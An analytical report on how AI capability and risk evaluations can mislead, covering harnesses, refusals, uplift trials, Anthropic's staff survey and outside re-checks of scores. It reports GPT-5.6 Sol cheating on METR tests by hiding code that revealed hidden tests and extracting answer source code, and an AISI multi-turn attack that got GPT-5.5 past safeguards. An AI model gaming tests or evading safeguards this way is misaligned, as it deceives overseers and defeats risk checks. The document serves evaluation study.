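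Outsiders can sometimes get a much higher score by changing the harness. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. This developer's claim about its own product deserves some caution, but the jump is similar to the one ARC Prize measured for Astra.

In other tests the harness hardly matters. METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised ones made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not show longer time horizons with the companies' harnesses. The Belgian research centre imec tried three harnesses on coding tasks with two models and got success rates between 44% and 53%. The effect is probably large when a harness removes something the task requires, such as memory in a long game, and small otherwise, but nobody can tell from the score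 alone which case applies.

### Refusals

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test of dangerous knowledge usually looks like a failure. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 40. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. If it had tried to answer every question, it could have scored between 45% and 85%, depending on how many of the 40 it knew.

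The usual way to avoid refusals is to test a version of the model without the safeguards. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes using a "helpful-only" version when one was available, and OpenAI gave METR a similar version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing the safeguarded model is also legitimate, because it shows what an ordinary user would get. But safeguards can fail after release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that publishing only the safeguarded results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed the safeguards.

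The measured strength of safeguards depends on how hard testers attack them. According to OpenAI's playbook, AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5 with a custom harness that inserted a reusable trick into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. Under this attack, the model produced forbidden material in response to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The same safeguards could have scored well on a test that used simple one-off requests.

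### When the model cheats

Recent models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one METR test, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

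The tester then has to decide what to do with these runs. METR published the 50% time horizon under each of three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first rule, counting a cheating run as a failure, is METR's standard method, but it may understate what the model can do. A model that has found the answers has no need to solve the problem, so its cheating doesn't show that it would have failed. Counting the run as a success may overstate the model's ability, because it credits the model with work it never did. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval had an upper limit of 11,400 hours,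 or more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. METR was an outside assessor, but after its own measurement failed, it relied partly on information from the company.

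Cheating can also go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and disqualified successes that came from cheating. A company could therefore decide how hard to look for cheating based on whether it wanted a high or low figure. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the company may influence the amount of cheating before anyone marks the runs. A model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

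### Small losses multiply

Several test settings can combine to give a company's model a low score even if none is obviously bad. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) studied academic papers on AI models, but its arithmetic applies equally to companies. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 63%, and at 90% each, they preserve only 39%. In the second case, a model that could solve 80% of the tasks under the best conditions would score 31%. These figures are only illustrations because, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, real settings interact, and a good choice in one place can make up for a poor one elsewhere. But a reviewer who checked the nine settings one at a time might find each acceptable and never question their combined effect.

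### The people on the other side of the comparison

Many inputs compare a model, or people using it, with other people. ARC Prize says that humans can completely solve its games, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because ARC Prize's claim is about whether people can solve every game, and OpenAI's estimate is about how efficiently a typical person plays.

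ARC Prize based its human baseline on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level it took the median number of moves among the people who finished, which probably makes the standard harder to beat because it leaves out those who gave up. But the participants had no scratch pad and could not write code, so ARC Prize cautions against a direct comparison with a separate test in which Astra could write its own programs. A virology test that Anthropic uses has a much tougher standard, because the human scores come from scientists who answered questions in their own specialities, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). "Better than humans" can therefore mean very different things in the two tests.

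For misuse, a more direct measure is uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the model's help. To measure it, researchers give one group the model, give a control group other tools, and compare the results. If the group with the model scores 60% and the control group scores 20%, the uplift is threefold. If the control group scores 40% instead, the uplift is only 1.5-fold, although the group with the model did just as well. A company could lower the uplift this way by recruiting more experienced people for both groups, if the experience mainly helps those without the model. More time or better search tools could have the same effect.

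The difficulty of the task matters too. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet group, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic acknowledged that the trial, which had only eight participants, provided no strong evidence either way, and helped to fund a larger one.

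### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Half of them studied biological subjects. The industry's Frontier Model Forum was one of the two main funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

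Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The internet-only group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the groups began with similar skills. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

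The participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

That result could mean that AI gave no uplift, or that the trial was too small to show any. A significance test measures how surprising the difference between the groups would be if AI made no difference, and in a small trial the difference can be unsurprising even when AI helps. With nine successes in total, chance plays a large part, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

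Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anyone succeeded in either group. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that interval, AI reduces the success rate by about a quarter, and at the top it more than doubles it. The estimated chance of some benefit was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but other findings also favored AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.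 On cell culture, the core task with the highest success rate, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they typically succeeded about six days sooner.

The most useful figure for a risk assessment is the upper end of the interval. The trial's results make an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. A smaller trial would have ruled out less, but its headline would probably also have been "no significant difference". A company could therefore get that headline without misreporting its results, by recruiting too few people. Anyone who reports that a trial found no uplift should have to give the largest uplift that the trial could not exclude.

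Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their estimate as the worst case for the most advanced models. The models they tested are more than a year old, and the participants may not have got the best out of them. For example, two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a very different result. On biology problems that people could solve at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The control groups had similar tools in both studies, so the tasks probably account for most of the difference. Laboratory work requires manual skill and patience that a chatbot can't supply. A company could cite the first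 study as evidence of low risk or the second as evidence of high risk, and it would have to say which kind of task its threat scenario depends on.

Zhang also found that the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. An uplift trial therefore measures the users' skill as well as the model's ability, so better training for the participants might raise the score.

### A trial that affected a decision

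By July 2025, only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic used its trial to help decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

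Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to the model. This is a pre-AI baseline, which matched Anthropic's threshold at the time. A control group with a rival's chatbot would probably have scored higher.

The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times. According to Anthropic, its threat analysis had indicated that risk would stay acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. A difference of 0.8 between the groups' scores would also have counted as significant.

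Groups this small make the control score an unreliable basis for a ratio. Anthropic gives it as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points are the spread between individuals, the average for about nine people is uncertain by roughly four points either way. A control score of 21% would have made the uplift 3 times, above the lower line, and a score of 29% would have made it about 2.2 times. A few people doing unusually well or badly over the two days could therefore have moved the model across the line.

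No model could have reached either of the figures in the upper line, which Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4 times, or a difference of 0.75. An uplift of 5 times would have been possible only if the control group had scored 20% or less.

Anthropic judged that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which it then applied. It also noted that written plans are a poor substitute for real laboratory work and that every participant's plan contained critical failures. Another company could have used the same figures to report that its model was below the threshold.

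## How reliable are surveys of a company's own staff as evidence of low risk?

Once a model passes a test, the test can no longer show that the model lacks the ability it measures. Anthropic had this problem in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The threshold in the system card was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score above which it could no longer rule out that ability, and the model scored 0.613. On a task to speed up low-level code, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours.

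In the system card, Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence on this question, and that it based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". In that month's risk report, Anthropic relied on the same survey when it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

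The two statements are compatible, because a model that could replace a junior researcher might still be far from automating a whole field of science, which was the subject of the risk report. But most of the tests were saturated, so the "very low" rating depended on getting a convincing "no" from the survey.

### What the 16 people answered

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools and software around it, was more than 50% likely to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles this time. But it acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

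At first, eleven of the 16 people said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said that it was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

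METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the survey. METR published the review on 8 May 2026 in two versions, one assessing the risk report as it stood and the other taking account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had the right to veto publication.

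The most basic fault was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 respondents had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR classed this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

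The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards at stake. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which an unsure respondent could easily take as a hint about the expected answer. METR thought it reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose and rated the framing only a minor issue.

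Contacting only the five people with worrying answers can bias the count even if nobody pressures them. Suppose that four of 16 people really think the model could replace a junior colleague, and that a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box. Six people will then answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the company contacts those six and they all answer honestly, the count falls to three. The person who mistakenly ticked no is never asked again, so the final count is one too low. People may also be less willing to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries.

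METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic considered that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. Only one person was involved, but without their answer the result was incomplete rather than unanimous, and readers of the risk report could not have known this. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, because the risk report omitted the word "modest". Larger improvements were a real possibility, since an experimental harness had more than doubled the model's best score on one task.

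Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about 19% of the time.

Little suggests that Anthropic needed every respondent to say no. It had set no cut-off in advance, and said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all kinds of work if a model had crossed the threshold. It could have published the original five yes answers and still argued that the model fell short. Crossing the threshold would also have required little extra of Anthropic. Opus 4.6 already had the required level of security, and the other requirement was a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, on which Anthropic had decided to publish a report anyway. Anthropic had also disclosed the first answers and the follow-ups in the system card,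 which is how outsiders knew to ask about them.

### Why METR agreed with the verdict anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR based its agreement on other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had by then used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private material on internal use and examples of the model's mistakes also helped, but METR still considered outside evidence necessary. Some of this evidence, including the months of public use, was available for a verdict in May but not for a release decision in February.

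METR also objected that research could speed up dramatically before it was fully automated, and Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation. Better survey questions would not have answered this objection. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the direction of the research, progress might become dangerously fast even though no researcher had a complete replacement. In that situation, sixteen well-informed employees could still honestly answer no to Anthropic's question.

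### What people report and what researchers measure

METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because it had seen them get this badly wrong in an experiment. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their projects. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. The random assignment should have prevented harder tasks from falling systematically into one group.

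On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR asked the developers afterwards, they believed that AI had cut the time by about a fifth, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work and knew it well. METR (2026) says it knows of no other study that compares perceived and measured gains in the same people on the same measure.

The developers in the trial overestimated how useful AI was, whereas critics of Anthropic's survey would worry that staff underestimate it. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake as the developers, they will overrate Claude, and a "no" from them is slightly more reassuring than it looks. But the trial was about how much time people save with a tool they have used, while Anthropic asked staff to forecast what a model could do with better software. METR was especially sceptical of answers about the upper limit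 of a model's ability from people who had spent little time with it. The trial therefore shows that errors in such judgments can be large, but not whether staff overestimated or underestimated Claude in February 2026.

It also concerned older AI tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results:

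| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates suggest time savings, but both intervals include zero. METR called the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. METR thought its estimate probably understated the benefit and that developers were probably faster with AI in early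 2026 than a year before.

This leaves no good current measurement to check self-reports against. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings ranging from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on tasks that seven of METR's technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. METR treated these estimates as a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

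### The answer depends on the question

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on which of three wordings it used.

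Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed for the rest. The average speed is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times normal. If the website is worth almost nothing to the project, the researcher has produced slightly less of value than in a week without AI. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, and guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys thought about speed, which would have inflated their answers.

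METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR leaned weakly towards this explanation, though its staff may also do different work from the other groups or have overreacted to the trial. If this explanation is right, what people have recently read about AI can noticeably change their answers, so the title and introduction of Anthropic's survey are more likely to have affected the answers it received.

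Seven people in METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey also has weaknesses, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

Like Anthropic, METR received contradictory answers. It gave every response points for inconsistencies, such as working hours that added up to an impossible total, and removed the ten of 359 responses with the most points. It applied this rule whether or not respondents rated AI highly. Anthropic contacted its five respondents for a similar reason, but it could have checked the other eleven for contradictions too.

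### From a survey to an index

Anthropic has since used larger polls and other kinds of evidence. METR reports that the system card for Mythos, the next model, includes a Slack poll of 130 people. A gentic.news article on what appears to be the same poll dates it to March 2026 and gives the median estimate as a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview. A sample of 130 is much better than 16, but a larger sample does not reduce errors that most respondents share. In METR's 2025 trial, the developers' average estimate was off by 40 points, and asking ten times as many similar people would probably have produced the same error with a narrower confidence interval.

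A fourfold increase in output also doesn't mean that AI progress is four times as fast, because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Anthropic's threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so a staff poll can no longer show directly whether it has been reached.

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than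 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

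This avoids some of the faults of the staff survey, because the index covers far more work than 16 people could describe and nobody has to remember or guess how long a task would have taken without AI. But it relies on the company's own product instead of staff to make the judgments. If a researcher corrected Claude in an unrecorded conversation, a model that reads only the records will overrate Claude's contribution. Using a separate model to do the rating may not help much, because two versions of Claude could misread the same records in the same way. Anthropic had already warned in the Opus 4.6 system card that its tests increasingly relied on its own models, and that a misaligned model could influence the tools used to measure its abilities. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals.

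The headline figure of 26% also depends on where the rater draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads". At least 64% of the work was rated AL3 ("collaborates"). If a more generous rater moved a tenth of that up one level, the 26% would become about 32%. How tasks are weighted matters too. If Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take ten hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. People who know the work could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would show how often they disagree with Claude.

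Anthropic may have had two motives for reporting a high figure in the index. It published the index five days after its chief executive had called for slower AI development, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months both supports that call and advertises Claude. Readers usually suspect a company of understating its risks, but here they have more reason to suspect overstatement.

The February figure gives some support to the staff survey, since a model that led less than 1% of the work was probably not about to replace junior researchers. There was no AL5 work in August, but Anthropic's old threshold may be nearer than that suggests, because entry-level researchers also work from general instructions under supervision, which is closer to AL4.

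### When to ask the staff

Anthropic has a good reason to look for evidence inside the company. It argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires direct evidence from developers. Independent researchers largely agree about the benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the trend.

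Some alternatives depend less on opinion. Chan and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, how much of a company's research spending goes on capital rather than labour. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research. These figures may show an acceleration before staff notice it, but they can't explain why a model fails at a particular job.

Staff are most useful for describing a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's respondents wrote that Opus 4.6 had the "raw power" for much junior research but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large bodies of code. METR later reached a similar view after gaining access to internal models at four companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when the results are easy to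 check, but do much worse when a task needs strategic judgment. The staff's comments were more informative than the number who answered no, and later evidence supported them better.

When few outsiders have used a new model, the people who work with it every day may be the best available source on how it handles long, loosely defined tasks. METR still considers surveys worthwhile because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and can address questions that no test does. It recommends that companies define precisely what they want to estimate, and preferably ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people whose output is in question. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with what they report later. Anthropic's question suits this approach because it had a three-month deadline. If the 16 respondents had given percentages in February,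 Anthropic could have checked them in May and learned whose judgment to trust for the next model.

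## How accurate and complete are the published figures when outsiders check them?

The most direct way to check a published score is to rerun the test. Epoch AI did this for eight models, each from a different developer, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's own, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

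### Eight models, one science test

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
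| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven came from the developers.

To decide whether a gap is bigger than chance would explain, Epoch divided it by the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its own measurement:

z = (published score − Epoch's score) / standard error

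By convention, a gap between two scores is significant if z, the gap divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone would cause only 5% of the time. None of the gaps met that threshold. The z values furthest from zero were 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1 for Mistral Large, and chance alone would produce gaps at least that large about a third of the time. For GPT-5, z was 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time.

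This is good evidence against gross exaggeration but much weaker evidence against slight exaggeration. A gap counted as significant only if it exceeded 3.9 points for Grok 4, 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1, and a little over 5 points on average. If one company had added three points to its true score, a test with the average standard error would have had about a 20% chance of detecting it. If the company had added five points, the chance would still have been slightly less than 50%.

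Averaging across the models gives a somewhat more precise estimate. The seven self-reported scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. This is consistent with anything from no exaggeration to an average exaggeration of about 3 points.

The test was probably also more lenient than necessary. Epoch's standard errors are close to what a single pass through 198 questions would give, which suggests that they mostly reflect luck in which questions the set contains. But the companies and Epoch used the same questions, so that luck affects both scores equally and can't explain a gap between them. Comparing the answers question by question would have detected smaller differences.

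Epoch also considered whether the companies had raised their scores by a known method, asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer, and found no evidence that they had. It acknowledged that it would not have detected a systematic fault in its own method, and that the results may not apply to other tests.

Anyone with access to a model can run GPQA Diamond, so a company that exaggerates its score can expect someone to notice, but outsiders can't check the score on a private test of weapons knowledge this way. Companies also want a high score in science and usually a low one for dangerous abilities. Epoch looked for overstatement and found none, which is little evidence about understatement.

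Most published results have no second published measurement to check them against. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

This result may seem to conflict with Epoch's finding because the two comparisons used different methods. Epoch ran one well-understood test in a consistent way on leading models. The larger collection mixes results from different settings, and changing the harness alone can move a score by tens of points. A disagreement between figures therefore doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, or even which figure is more accurate.

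Readers usually can't work out the cause because the necessary details are missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

### When the tested model was not the released one

Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's check, but it is also a well-known case of a published score that misled people. When Meta launched the model in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena later added the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd.

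Meta had described the entry as experimental, so the figure was not false. The company said it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and LMArena changed its rules for developers. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

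Later that April, Singh and colleagues at several universities and at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, published a study of LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the site in the months before the Llama 4 launch. Developers could choose which variant's score to make public. LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it was not unfair if some chose to test more than others.

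Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates the result even if every score is measured honestly. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, just by luck. Fresh votes on the winning variant would remove this error, but until then a company that published the first figure would benefit from the inflated score.

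The same trick could make a model look safer. A company could test 27 versions for dangerous knowledge and report the lowest score, and readers couldn't correct for this unless they knew how many versions it had tested. McCaslin and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* and say the practice it describes might spread to safety testing. They also mention companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.

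OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch. No other model had reached 2%. The version released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that month.

The two tests differed in several ways. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. The problem sets were also different, with 180 problems in the older one and 290 in the newer one. The model had changed too, and OpenAI staff said they had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's later result. The 25% was probably a real result, but most customers could not buy the system that achieved it.

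Another reason for suspicion was that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch did not disclose until the day OpenAI announced o3. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also admitted that it should have been more open, and arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI so it could test for an unfair advantage.

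Other models have since replaced Llama 4 and o3, but a risk assessment can have the same fault in the other direction. If a company tests an early or restricted version and then releases a stronger one, the reassuring score doesn't describe the model people use.

### The same model on a virology test

One of o3's safety figures also gave an incomplete picture. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%.

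SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the second pair shows a clear improvement. Both models may have already reached a ceiling on the easier format.

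Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the easier format for this reason. It named the format in its report, which came out before SecureBio published its recommended method. OpenAI also made another test, ProtocolQA, harder by replacing multiple choice with open-ended questions, and it explained that change clearly. The virology figure was still a problem because readers could not tell how much it depended on the format.

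### How much the reports contain

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, companies and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. They cover the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and marked it, how they got the model to perform, the results, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives because a test marked by people needs different details from one marked by a model.

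Each STREAM criterion has a minimum standard for partial credit and a higher one for full credit. For example, a report should give the average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs. A company can leave out details that might help an attacker and still get credit if an independent third party confirms them. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test could score well if the company described it fully.

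Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts separately assessed most of the tests, all three authors resolved disagreements together, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

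The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they had not broken any promise to follow it. The standard also excludes uplift trials, so Anthropic got no credit for describing the trial that influenced its decision on Opus 4. But these reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their leading models, or had written too little about biology and chemistry to allow a useful comparison.

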